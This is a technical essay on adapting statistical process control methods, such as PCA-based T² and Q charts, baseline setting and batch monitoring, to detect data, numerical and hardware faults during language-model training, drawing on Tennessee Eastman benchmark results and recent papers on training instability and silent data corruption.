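The advantage disappears when several signals are faulty at once. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) simulated simultaneous faults in two of six signals. Ordinary contributions to Q identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases. The reconstruction method also did worse than simply measuring how far each signal was from its own mean. The paper showed that smearing tends to increase with the correlation between signals, and recommended detecting faults jointly but then inspecting the signals one at a time, unless the components have a clear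 physical meaning. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Fuentes García and Macía Fernández) also found one-signal-at-a-time diagnosis more reliable, using both simulated and realistic data.

This advice probably suits training runs, because bad training data would likely disturb many signals together. Knowledge of how the signals affect each other would also help. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* (2002) describes a method that combines healthy data with a plant engineer's map of cause and effect. The method outperformed PCA at detecting and identifying faults in a simulated plant. For a neural network, part of such a map is already known, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

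### Results on the Tennessee Eastman plant

The Eastman Chemical Company developed the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is the standard test for fault detection methods. Its reactor, condenser, separator, stripper and compressor turn several gases into two products. Researchers can introduce 21 faults at known times and compare methods on the same data.

In *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, Rato and Reis (2013) recorded 52 signals every three minutes and introduced each fault after eight hours. They kept 17 principal components. Formula-based limits can give very different false-alarm rates for different methods, so they adjusted every limit by trial and error until it produced 1% false alarms on a second healthy dataset. They measured the detection rate as the share of readings above the limit after a fault began.

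On the better of the two charts for each fault, PCA detected eleven faults at rates of 90% or more. It did much less well on another seven, with rates between 12% and 64%. It effectively missed faults 3, 9 and 15, with rates of 3% to 4% when healthy data would give 1%. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a prediction-based version of T² that Rato and Reis proposed:

| Fault | What goes wrong | T² | Q | Prediction-based T² |
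|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Temperature of feed D jumps | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | Reactor cooling water temperature jumps | 22% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | Condenser cooling water temperature jumps | 26% | 22% | 99.9% |
| 9 | Temperature of feed D fluctuates | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | Temperature of feed C fluctuates | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| 13 | Reaction rates drift slowly | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| 15 | Condenser cooling valve sticks | 4% | 1% | 39% |
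| 19 | Unknown | 12% | 6% | 97% |

Fault 4 shows most clearly why a Q chart is useful. The plant's controller probably increases the flow of cooling water to hold the reactor's temperature steady, so most readings stay within their usual ranges, but the flow no longer has its usual relation to the other readings. Heo and Lee found an even wider gap for this fault on a much larger dataset, with detection rates of 9% for T² and 99% for Q.

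A fault with a low detection rate can still raise an early alarm. In one simulation run that Heo and Lee plotted, fault 5 began after reading 160 and Q crossed its limit by reading 162, about six minutes later. But Q fell back below the limit around reading 400, about 12 hours after the fault began, although the fault was still present. An engineer who looked at the chart only then would have concluded that the plant was healthy. Users of these charts should therefore keep an alarm open until someone has explained it, even if the statistic returns to normal by itself.

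For the faults that PCA detects well, the detection rates also give an upper bound on the time to the first alarm. Each test has 800 readings after the fault begins. For fault 1, a change in the composition of a feed, the Q chart detects 99.5% of these and misses four, so the first alarm came within about 15 minutes. For fault 13, a slow drift, 5% of the readings, or 40, were below the limit, so the first alarm came within about two hours. With one reading every 500 training steps, the same delays in readings would correspond to roughly 2,500 and 20,000 steps.

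Small, slow faults take even longer to detect. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (a 2020 paper on the same plant) notes that combining PCA with cumulative sums can reveal such faults, but only a relatively long time after they begin. In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever computed T² from cumulative sums and detected three faults that earlier methods had missed, again with a significant delay. They charted only the signals relevant to those faults, and an engineer facing an unknown fault wouldn't know which signals to choose.

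PCA treats each reading as a separate snapshot of a plant in a steady state, so it ignores how readings change over time. Rato and Reis first tried adding the three previous readings of every signal to the table before running PCA, which improved some detection rates but left the same three faults undetected. Their prediction-based version uses past readings to estimate the current one, then charts the difference. Faults 5, 10, 16 and 19 went from mostly missed to almost always detected, but faults 3 and 9 remained undetected. Heo and Lee left faults 3, 9 and 15 out of their tests because, they said, these faults cause no observable change in the data's statistics. If so, no choice of limit would help.

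*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses a neural network that learns to forecast the plant's next reading and the uncertainty of that forecast. The system raises an alarm when the actual reading is too far from the forecast, so the alarm limits move with the process. After an alarm, the engineer compares each signal with its forecast, which is close to the one-at-a-time inspection that Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend.

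However, more flexible models have their own risks. Heo and Lee replaced PCA with neural networks that compress the 52 signals to a few numbers and reconstruct the signals from those numbers, which allows for curved relations between signals. Their best design raised Q's average detection rate over 17 faults from 72% to 77% but lowered T²'s from 63% to 58%. One of the larger networks fitted the healthy training data so closely that its Q chart raised false alarms on 99.9% of new healthy readings. This network was trained on 250,000 healthy readings, far more than a training run could supply at one per checkpoint.

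Heo and Lee also give an example of how hard diagnosis can be even when the fault is known. For fault 1, the PCA contribution plot pointed to the flow in stream 4 and to the reactor's total feed. They count this as a mistake because they take the root cause to be the separate feed of chemical A. But the benchmark's list of faults, which Rato and Reis reproduce, places fault 1 in the composition of stream 4, so by that description the plot pointed to the right stream.

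### From plant sensors to activations

The 52 signals of the Tennessee Eastman plant are measurements and control settings with known meanings. An engineer could instead apply PCA directly to a model's activations to try to catch changes nobody had thought to name. Researchers have tested principal component features on finetuned models, but several problems make raw activations much harder to monitor than the plant's signals.

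One problem is the shortage of healthy checkpoints. Suppose the engineer records 5,000 of a layer's activations at every checkpoint, each averaged over a fixed set of prompts. A baseline of 100 checkpoints would contain no information about normal movement along at least 4,901 of the 5,000 directions. Using more prompts would make each average more precise but wouldn't add checkpoints. The plant's standard dataset has 500 healthy readings, about ten times the number of signals. Collecting even 500 checkpoints, at one every 500 steps, would take about 70% of a run as long as DeepSeek-V4's pretraining.

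Knowing normal behaviour perfectly wouldn't solve the problem either. A T² chart of 200 signals already tends to miss a jump in one of them, and with 5,000 the noise is much worse. If the averages were independent, a fault would have to shift them by about 15 standard deviations along a single direction to raise the expected T² to the 1% control limit, whereas a chart of that direction alone would have its limit at 2.6. Real activations are correlated, so the actual gap would probably be smaller.

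A harmful change may also occur along a direction in which healthy models hardly vary, because PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not be related to safety. Tveten and Glad argue in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) that the directions of least variance are often the most useful for detecting change. They build on Tveten's earlier proof that, for two normally distributed signals, the principal component with less variance is more sensitive when one mean shifts, one variance grows or the correlation changes. If both means or both variances change, neither component is always more sensitive.

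Q covers the low-variance directions but gives them little weight. With 15 components kept, Heo and Lee's Q limit was about 34. A discarded combination of variables whose standard deviation is normally 0.1 could move by ten standard deviations and add only 1 to Q.

Tveten and Glad simulate many possible changes in the mean, variance or correlation of the signals, measure how strongly each direction responds, and monitor only the most responsive ones. Their procedure almost always selects some of the directions with the least variance. An AI developer could adapt this by finetuning copies of a model on known bad data and recording which directions respond. The resulting chart would suit faults like those the developer had tried, but might well miss others.

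The most serious objection to charting raw activations is that Q also rises when a model learns something new and harmless. In a plant that makes the same product all year, the relations between signals should stay the same, so a break in them is suspicious. But a model that begins to learn a new programming language may develop activation patterns that no earlier checkpoint had, and Q would rise just as it would for a harmful change. Batch versions of PCA exist for processes that change on a schedule, but they need records of earlier healthy batches, and few developers have many comparable runs of a frontier model.

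Still, monitoring raw activations could catch faults that a chart of chosen signals misses, because the chart covers only what its designers thought to include. If they track honesty and harmfulness but a fault mainly affects something else, the chosen signals may stay flat while the activations change a great deal. Contribution plots wouldn't help much to interpret an alarm on raw activations, since a list of numbered activations means little to the person who receives it. But engineers could save the activations and use them to investigate after another signal raises an alarm.

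A few dozen chosen signals look like the better starting point for the alarms. They might include gradient norms for groups of layers, probe outputs and positions along trait directions. A baseline of 100 checkpoints is small but can support a PCA model of that size, and an engineer can look up each signal by name after an alarm. Even with so few signals, PCA is useful for detecting when the usual relations between them break. This setup is also much closer to the Tennessee Eastman tests, in which people who understood the plant had already chosen what to measure.

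## What counts as normal in a run that is meant to change

A standard control chart compares new readings with those from a steady process, but a training run is meant to change. Engineers deliberately change the learning rate and the data while the model keeps learning, and each checkpoint resembles the one before it. Before a developer can chart an internal signal, someone has to decide how that signal should behave at each point in a healthy run.

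### Setting the baseline and using it

Engineers use control charts in two phases. In Phase I, they study a fixed set of past readings, remove any that have a known special cause, and compute control limits from the rest. In Phase II, they keep those limits and compare new readings with them. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) adds a stage beforehand for deciding what to measure and one afterwards for checking that the limits still fit.

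Most research concerns Phase II, but *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) points out that Phase II's success depends on Phase I. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) quotes Shewhart's 1939 view that "the most difficult job of all is to choose the sample". Part of the difficulty is that an engineer needs a model of normal variation to judge whether the baseline is stable, but can't fit that model properly until the baseline is stable. Even 50 healthy readings have a 12.6% probability of producing at least one false alarm, so Jones-Farmer and colleagues advise against deleting readings just because they fall outside the limits.

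A fault that is already present in Phase I becomes part of normal. Suppose a fault raises a signal by two standard deviations and has affected part of a long baseline. The faulty readings raise the estimated mean and inflate the estimated standard deviation, and both effects push up the upper limit. If the readings are independent, the chart then takes this long to raise an alarm about the same fault in Phase II:

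| Share of the baseline with the fault | Average readings before an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 50% | about 1,700 |
| All | 370 |

The last figure is the ordinary false-alarm rate. If someone later fixed the fault, about one healthy reading in six would set off an alarm.

Robust statistics reduce the damage by using estimates of the mean and spread that a few odd readings barely affect. Ebadi and colleagues simulated baselines in which 10% or 20% of readings had the same fault that appeared later, and their chart performed about as well as with a clean baseline. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) reports that heavy contamination made conventional charts of a process's variability raise a false alarm every 38.5 samples on average, while one robust estimator kept the average at 364, close to the intended value. But these methods need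 most of the baseline to be healthy, so they wouldn't help if the developer had used a flawed dataset since the first step.

A short baseline makes the limits unreliable even for a single signal. With 50 independent readings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%. If it is 10% too low, false alarms come every 144 readings instead of every 370. If it is 10% too high, they come about every 1,030 readings, but the chart misses more faults. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) distinguishes a chart's average performance over all the baselines an engineer might have collected from its performance with the one actually collected, which is the performance a developer with a single frontier run will get.

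### Checkpoints that resemble each other

These figures assume independent readings, and successive checkpoints are anything but independent. Statisticians call the correlation between successive readings of the same signal autocorrelation. In the simplest model of it,

deviation now = φ × previous deviation + new random noise

where φ is close to 1 for a signal that changes slowly. With φ = 0.95, 100 baseline readings pin down the mean only about as well as two or three independent ones. Taking readings more often adds little, because readings that are closer together are also more alike.

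The effect of autocorrelation on a T² chart depends on how the engineer estimates the covariance matrix, as Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) showed in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*. They simulated pairs of signals with 500 baseline readings. With the ordinary estimate, which measures scatter around the overall mean, false alarms became rarer than intended. This means that the standard limit is too high and real shifts take longer to detect.

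Another way to estimate a signal's variance is from the differences between successive readings. Statisticians recommend this for baselines that may contain a jump or a drift, because neither has much effect on most of the differences. But if successive readings resemble each other, the differences are small and the method underestimates the variance. With φ = 0.95, the estimate is only 5% of the true variance, and about half of all healthy readings would fall outside limits set at three estimated standard deviations.

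One remedy is to keep charting the signal but adjust the limits, usually by simulation, until the false-alarm rate is right. Another is to chart the residual, the difference between each reading and its forecast, as Rato and Reis did on the Tennessee Eastman plant. Residuals from a good forecast are roughly independent, so the usual limits apply. In *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, Wieringa (1998) compared the two methods and found that adjusted limits work better when successive readings are positively correlated, as they usually are in practice. In *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data*, Zhang notes that residual charts suit any autocorrelated data but sometimes detect faults poorly.

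Suppose a signal has φ = 0.9 and a fault permanently raises its mean by one standard deviation. The forecast for the first faulty reading doesn't include the shift, so the residual jumps by 2.3 of its own standard deviations and has a 24% chance of crossing the limit. Later forecasts start from the raised level, so the average residual drops to 0.23 standard deviations and the chance of an alarm falls to about one in 290 per reading, barely above the one in 370 for a healthy process. A residual chart therefore has only one good chance to catch a lasting shift. Wieringa designed a modified residual chart that did better than both standard remedies under positive autocorrelation.

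### How batch plants handle a moving target

Manufacturers of polymers and drugs often work in batches. Each batch starts from a recipe, follows a planned path of temperatures and pressures, and ends, so it never reaches a steady state. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) monitors such a process by using multiway principal component analysis to compare each new batch with the path that good batches had taken.

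They used data from a DuPont reactor that took about two hours to make a batch of polymer in two stages. Sensors recorded 10 signals at 100 points in each batch, but the laboratory's quality result usually arrived at least 12 hours after the batch had finished. From 55 past batches, Nomikos and MacGregor chose 36 with normal operation and acceptable product as the baseline. They then built the model in four steps:

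1. Align the batches, so that the same time point always refers to the same stage of the process.
2. Unfold the data by placing all of a batch's readings in one row, with the 10 signals at the first time point followed by the 10 at the second, and so on. This gives a table of 36 rows and 1,000 columns.
3. Subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The column means trace the average path, so the table now holds each batch's departures from that path.
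4. Run an ordinary principal component analysis on the table. Nomikos and MacGregor kept three components, which accounted for a little over half of the variation.

The components describe how whole batches differ, including how early deviations relate to later ones. T² and Q then work much as they do for a plant running at steady state.

Aligning batches was easy at DuPont because the process was well automated. Where batches run at different speeds, Nomikos and MacGregor suggest replacing clock time with a measured quantity that always rises from the same start to the same end, such as the share of raw material converted. For pretraining, the obvious choice is the number of tokens processed. Training loss is a worse choice because a fault can change the loss and so match the run to the wrong part of its baseline.

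While a batch is still running, the right-hand part of its row is empty. Nomikos and MacGregor tried three ways of filling it:

- **Assume the rest of the batch will follow the average path.** Q responds quickly to a fault, but the component scores respond slowly, especially early on.
- **Assume the current deviations will last until the end.** The scores respond faster and Q becomes less sensitive. This worked well in most of the cases they investigated.
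- **Estimate the missing values from the readings so far and their usual correlations.** This seemed best once at least 10% of the batch was complete. Before that, it could give large scores for no good reason.

To set the limits, they ran each of the 36 good batches through the same procedure as if the batch were still in progress, and recorded its statistics at every time point. Because 36 values is a small sample, they pooled each time point with the two before it and the two after it, which gave 180 values. The limits widen and narrow over the course of a batch.

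The method caught a problem in batch 49, whose quality was borderline. Q crossed its limit between time points 57 and 65, when four signals deviated from their averages together, and later returned to normal. Nomikos and MacGregor's *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis* describes a separate simulation in which one of the raw materials was contaminated. The individual signals looked almost normal, but when the contamination was present from the start, the joint charts flagged it within the first 15 of the batch's 200 readings.

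The analysis also found nothing unusual in three of the eight DuPont batches whose quality was well outside the acceptable range. Whatever spoiled those three didn't show up in the 10 signals, so a better baseline wouldn't have caught them.

The method also requires comparable runs. After a change such as a new catalyst, engineers have to collect a new set of good batches. Even routine cleaning of the DuPont reactor altered its heat transfer so much that the model was unsuitable for the next few batches. A frontier developer typically changes far more between models, so even its few full-size runs may not be comparable.

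### Candidate baselines for training

A developer could take a baseline from several places, each with its own blind spot:

| Baseline | What it assumes | Fault it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier full-size runs | The design, data and schedule are close enough to compare | One that all the runs share, such as a bug in common code |
| Small proxy runs | Signals change in a similar way at both sizes | One that engineers mistake for an effect of size |
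| A parallel healthy run | The second run really is healthy | Any flaw in the data or code that both runs use |
| The run's own recent past | Recent readings are healthy | Slow drift, or a fault present from the start |
| Residuals from a forecast | The forecast was fitted to healthy changes | A lasting shift, after the first reading or so |

Small proxy runs are the only full-length baseline that a developer could afford to repeat dozens of times. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they would transfer to larger runs. The researchers finetuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, recorded activations for the same 750 prompts at each checkpoint, and measured how much the shape of this cloud of points changed between checkpoints. In every model, a burst of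 change came early and then died down. The pattern recurred when they retrained three of the models with different random seeds. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, change peaked near step 20 and followed nearly the same curve in every repeat.

This supports the premise that normal change can be characterised, at least in short finetuning runs on small models. However, the burst peaked earlier in the larger models. One measure of the cloud's structure also fell in the three models that started from pretraining alone, but rose in the one that had already been trained to follow instructions. A proxy would therefore need the same kind of starting point as the main run, and engineers would have to correct for the difference in when the burst peaks.

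A parallel healthy run is the cleanest comparison for faults that affect only one copy, such as those from a defective chip, which is why experiments that deliberately inject faults use one. At frontier scale, a full parallel run would double the cost of training. A short one, started from a shared checkpoint when something looks wrong, would be much cheaper.

The run's own recent past is a convenient baseline because it is always available and takes no extra work to collect. In an adaptive baseline, the engineer updates the mean, and perhaps the limits, as new readings arrive. Gradual changes then cause few alarms, whether they are normal learning or harmful. Suppose the baseline is an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.1, and a harmful drift raises the signal by 0.05 standard deviations per reading. The baseline follows the drift and settles 0.05/0.1, or half a standard deviation,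 behind it. The chart would raise an alarm about once in 160 readings, however far the signal had moved. With a fixed baseline, the chance that a reading exceeds the limit would reach one half by the 60th reading. castlaboratory's *Phase I and Phase II*, part of a charting package's documentation, gives the same warning about re-estimating limits each time.

Self-starting charts are a version of this approach that begins after only a few readings and updates the baseline after each reading that raises no alarm. Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn that a shift early in the process can badly contaminate the estimates, because there is little other data. One remedy they describe is to run the chart backwards later, from the latest reading. A fault that came and went early in the run would then show up as a departure from more recent behaviour. Detecting a slow drift that is still going on requires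 a fixed reference, such as an early, thoroughly tested checkpoint. Healthy learning also moves the model away from that checkpoint, so distance from it can't serve as an ordinary alarm, but someone should be able to explain why the model has moved so far.

### Planned changes and resets

A planned change can affect a signal much more than a fault does. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model under four conditions. In the standard run, the learning rate fell during training. A second run used the same data but kept the learning rate high. The other two used the standard schedule, with poorer data in the first half of training and the standard data afterwards. For the first half, one of them repeated a tenth of the data ten times and dropped the rest, and the other used a version of the data that a language model had rewritten into more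 common words and forms.

The exponent α summarises how a weight matrix's strength is spread across directions. One signal was the share of matrices with α between 2 and 6, a range that researchers associate with well-trained layers.

| Run | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 72,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| Learning rate kept high | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Repeated data, then standard | 79.9% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
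| Rewritten data, then standard | 77.2% | 78.1% | 77.2% |

At step 20,000, the different learning-rate schedule had moved the signal by 24 percentage points, while the poorer data had moved it by less than five. Limits set using a run with a different schedule would be useless for detecting the data problem. By the end, the run with rewritten data was 1.4 points below the standard one. Zou and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage, and their layer-by-layer measurements support this interpretation, but an engineer would need to know how much repeated healthy runs differ before drawing conclusions from such a small gap.

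Other signals separated the two causes better. A measure of how unevenly the weights changed was nearly the same whatever the data, but varied with the learning-rate schedule. Changes in effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a weight matrix, depended mainly on the data. Before a planned drop in the learning rate, engineers could use proxy runs to find out which signals the drop affects, suspend the limits on those, and keep the other limits in force.

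A new data mixture is harder to handle because it gives engineers a reason to reset the limits and is also a likely way for harmful data to get in. If they reset the limits when the mixture changes, they treat whatever came in with the new data as normal. Collecting 100 new baseline readings would also leave the run without tested limits for 50,000 steps. In the repeated-data run, by contrast, the poor data would have counted as normal if the baseline had come from the first half, so any alarm would have come when the data improved.

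Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regularly using recent readings that raised no alarm to check whether the limits still fit. They suggest that more frequent false alarms could prompt a check. This needs care in a training run, because a developing fault also makes alarms more frequent, and engineers under pressure to continue may be too quick to call them false. A safer rule would let engineers reset the limits only for a planned change that someone had recorded in advance, along with which signals it should move and in which direction. Movement in any other signal would still need an explanation.

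Engineers could also test the change before committing to it by briefly training two copies from the last checkpoint before the switch, one on the old mixture and one on the new. Both copies would make ordinary progress, so the difference between them would come mostly from the new data. The comparison would give people something specific to investigate while going back was still easy, though it wouldn't show whether the difference was harmful.

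The switch to reinforcement learning invalidates more of the old baseline than any other transition, because the objective changes and the model starts learning from its own attempts. If the early burst that Malhotra and colleagues saw in finetuning also occurs here, limits set during the burst would be too wide for the rest of the stage, but waiting for it to pass would leave the most eventful period unmonitored. In their experiments, runs on the three kinds of training data looked nearly the same during the burst and diverged mainly towards the end, so a normal-looking start would be weak evidence of a healthy run.

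However, developers may have more comparable runs at this stage than in pretraining. Copies trained in similar ways from the same checkpoint, like DeepSeek-V4's specialists, are about as close as a frontier developer gets to a set of batches from one reactor. Developers could compare each copy with the others, although a fault in the shared checkpoint would still look normal in all of them.

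## Signals of numerical and software faults

A chip that returns wrong numbers is much like a faulty sensor or a sticking valve. Researchers can compare its output with the correct result, and they can cause the fault on purpose and record which signals change. The evidence for early internal signals is therefore more direct for these faults than for changes in a model's character.

### Rounding errors in attention

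Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, deliberately degraded the arithmetic used to train a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Here the router picked 6 of 128, so each token used about 1 billion parameters.

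The fault was in attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model computes a query for one token and a key for another, and their product gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. Many developers use FlashAttention, a fast program that never stores the full table of scores, so engineers have to modify the program or repeat the calculation to monitor for abnormal scores.

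In 2025, Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao showed that rounding errors in FlashAttention's gradient calculation can push the weights in a consistent direction. Computers store the numbers in this calculation as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. To exaggerate the errors, Huang and colleagues cut the fraction to two bits, one bit or none in two quantities that the calculation uses. With no fraction bits, every number is reduced to a power of two.

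Each error is tiny, but errors in a consistent direction add up in proportion to their number, n, while random errors partly cancel and grow only with √n. After 10,000 errors, the consistent part has grown by a factor of 10,000 and the random part by only about 100. The weight updates should therefore become concentrated in a few directions.

Stable rank measures this concentration. A matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down, give its strength along each of its main directions, and

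stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Ten equal singular values give a stable rank of 10. If the first is twice as large as each of the other nine, the stable rank falls to 13/4, or 3.25.

Huang and colleagues measured both the raw weights and the change in the weights over the previous 500 steps. Raw weights still contain the random values from which training began, and these can hide a recent fault. Subtracting the weights of 500 steps earlier removes the starting values and leaves only the recent updates. The table compares the run without fraction bits with a healthy run at step 15,000:

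| Measure, as a share of the healthy run's value | Recent updates | Raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 51% | 96% |
| Effective rank | 87% | 97% |

The strongest direction's share of the update had roughly doubled. Update size was 104% of the healthy value, so a chart of size alone would have shown little. Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test was still rising. The loss began rising near step 19,000, about 4,000 steps later.

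Attention uses the query and key weights only through their product, so Huang and colleagues also measured how recent updates changed that product. This made milder faults easier to see. With one fraction bit, the effective rank at step 35,000 was 26% lower than in the healthy run when measured on the product, and 17% lower when measured on the separate weights. With two bits, the gaps were 10% and 3.5%. The loss in the one-bit run began rising near step 36,000, 1,000 steps after this measurement, so these figures don't establish how much warning a milder fault would give.

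The method depends heavily on comparing updates with those of the healthy twin run at the same step, because updates can have a low stable rank in healthy training too, and the normal value changes as training proceeds. A frontier developer would not have such a twin run. Huang and colleagues also do not report how much repeated healthy runs differ, which an engineer would need to know to set a control limit. A 49% fall in stable rank probably exceeds ordinary variation, but a 3.5% fall in effective rank may not.

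### Router entropy

Huang and colleagues also monitored the router, which can fail by relying too heavily on one expert. For each token, the router gives every expert a probability p, and the entropy of these probabilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With 128 experts, entropy is 4.85 if all are equally likely and 0 if one is certain.

Some developers instead track how similar the router's weights for different experts are. But adding the same numbers to the router's weights for every expert changes their similarity without changing which experts the router chooses. Two healthy open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, have average similarities of about 0 and 0.5, yet both have an entropy of about 94% of the maximum.

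Entropy has no universal healthy value either. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averages only about half the maximum and falls sharply in the deeper layers. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is part of the design or a fault in training.

The router monitor was tested under different training settings. Without the usual penalty for overusing some experts, higher learning rates made router entropy fall earlier and further. With the penalty, entropy recovered in several runs but stayed low at the highest learning rate. Small batches also made lasting concentration on a few experts more likely. Entropy therefore responds to known causes of trouble, but these tests don't give a warning time comparable to the 4,000 steps for attention.

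Each monitor responded mainly to faults in its own part of the network. At step 15,000 of the most severe attention fault, the effective rank of the change in the query-key product was about 13% below normal, while router entropy differed from normal by less than 0.6%. Removing the router's penalty at the two lowest learning rates changed the entropy curves by about 16% and the attention curves by less than 2%. An engineer could therefore treat the first signal to change as a clue to the faulty module, which would make diagnosis easier than with contribution plots that spread a fault's effect across healthy signals. However, the evidence covers only two modules, and a fault that continues long enough may spread to both.

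### A signal that should average zero

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, looked for a signal that an engineer could interpret without a healthy twin. Every weight matrix has one input direction, u, that it amplifies most. For an input h to that layer, spectral alignment is

(h · u) / (‖h‖ ‖u‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. In a healthy layer, some inputs should give positive values and others negative ones, so the average over a batch stays near zero. If nearly all the values take the same sign, the layer is responding to different inputs in much the same way. Qiu and colleagues show, for a simplified network, that training then strengthens the dominant direction further. Activations and gradients grow with it, until the loss explodes.

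Average alignment fell before the loss exploded in two training runs. In a small GPT-2 model with low-precision FlashAttention, it fell below −0.2 by step 6,671, while in a stable run it stayed near zero. The largest singular value of the affected weights did not look abnormal until around step 8,000, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. In a model with half a billion parameters and a learning rate five times too high, alignment fell to about −0.2 by step 76, and the explosion came around step 647.

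Other signals were harder to interpret. A largest singular value of 7.5 was normal in the first model, but a value of about 2.5 preceded failure in the second. The gradient norm fell as the first model neared its explosion, which an engineer could easily have taken for a good sign. The stable rank of the raw attention weights was about 9 in both the stable and the failing run, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that this kind of fault does not show in the raw weights.

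However, Qiu and colleagues chose which layers to chart after other measurements had shown where the problem was. An engineer watching a live run would have to monitor every layer, and the paper doesn't report how often alignment drifts from zero in healthy layers. Two failures are also too few to show that the same warning precedes other kinds of explosion.

### Chips that return wrong numbers

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces an incorrect result without reporting an error. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), Google experienced a disruption from this cause about every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run.

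Researchers flipped individual bits during matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Flipping a sign or fraction bit made no noticeable difference to the loss, but flipping an exponent bit can make a number enormously larger. Faults did the most damage in the backward pass, which computes gradients, because a bad gradient directly changes the weights.

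Altenbernd and colleagues' detector tracks R, the average size of the weight updates in whichever group of parameters is changing most. It raises an alarm when

change in R > μ / (α √(rise in gradient norm))

where μ is the average change in R during the warm-up phase and α sets the sensitivity. A jump in R therefore needs to be less extreme to raise an alarm if the gradient norm has jumped too. An infinite or undefined gradient norm also raises an alarm.

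After an alarm, the program repeats the training step with the same data. If a temporary fault caused the jump, the second result should differ. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults and recomputation. Detection added about 1% to the running time. Across the three model sizes, undetected faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The tests used unusually frequent faults in the most sensitive calculations, and the researchers turned the faults off during recomputation, whereas a real defective chip might keep producing them.

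Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted different parts of the network and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Faults in most of the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, caused large spikes that faded. Faults in queries and keys were harder to detect because they barely moved the loss at first, but they left the largest lasting change of any forward fault. Attention converts its scores into shares that add up to one, so later activations look normal even when the model attends to the wrong tokens. The altered attention then affects subsequent weight updates.

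Altenbernd and colleagues found forward faults mostly harmless. Xia and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because they corrupted up to 100,000 numbers at a time. They could also detect smaller effects, because the final losses of their repeated healthy runs differed by less than 0.0005, while the comparable spread in the other study was 0.006. But if Xia and colleagues' result holds for large models, it weakens the premise that faults disturb the signals, because the forward faults with the most lasting effects are also among the least visible.

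Xia and colleagues calculate queries and keys twice and check that the results match. To detect other faults in the forward pass, they compare the GPUs with one another. Each GPU processes different text with the same weights, so each GPU's signal can be compared with the median across the others. This provides a healthy reference at every step without a second run, but it can't reveal a fault that affects all the GPUs equally.

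A more sensitive comparison catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. On a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters, the most sensitive setting caught all 96 test faults but raised false alarms on 33 of 200 healthy steps. The setting the researchers chose raised no false alarms on those steps but caught only 17 of 48 faults that corrupted 10 numbers and 41 of 48 that corrupted 100,000. A longer test on two models produced one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. At that rate, a run of 350,000 steps would have about 215, which would be tolerable because each one only makes the program repeat a step. But a frontier run compares far more GPUs than the six in this test, so it might produce more false alarms.

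Their third protection prevents damage without detecting anything. The program multiplies the loss by a large power of two before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. In between, the gradients have larger exponents, so a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it. The table shows how much each protection limited the rise in final loss for the Llama model:

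| Protection | 10 numbers corrupted | 100,000 numbers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | No finite loss |
| Checking queries and keys | 0.0169 | 0.0903 |
| Comparing GPUs | 0.0144 | 0.0902 |
| Scaling gradients | 0.0003 | No finite loss |
| All three | About 0 | 0.0006 |

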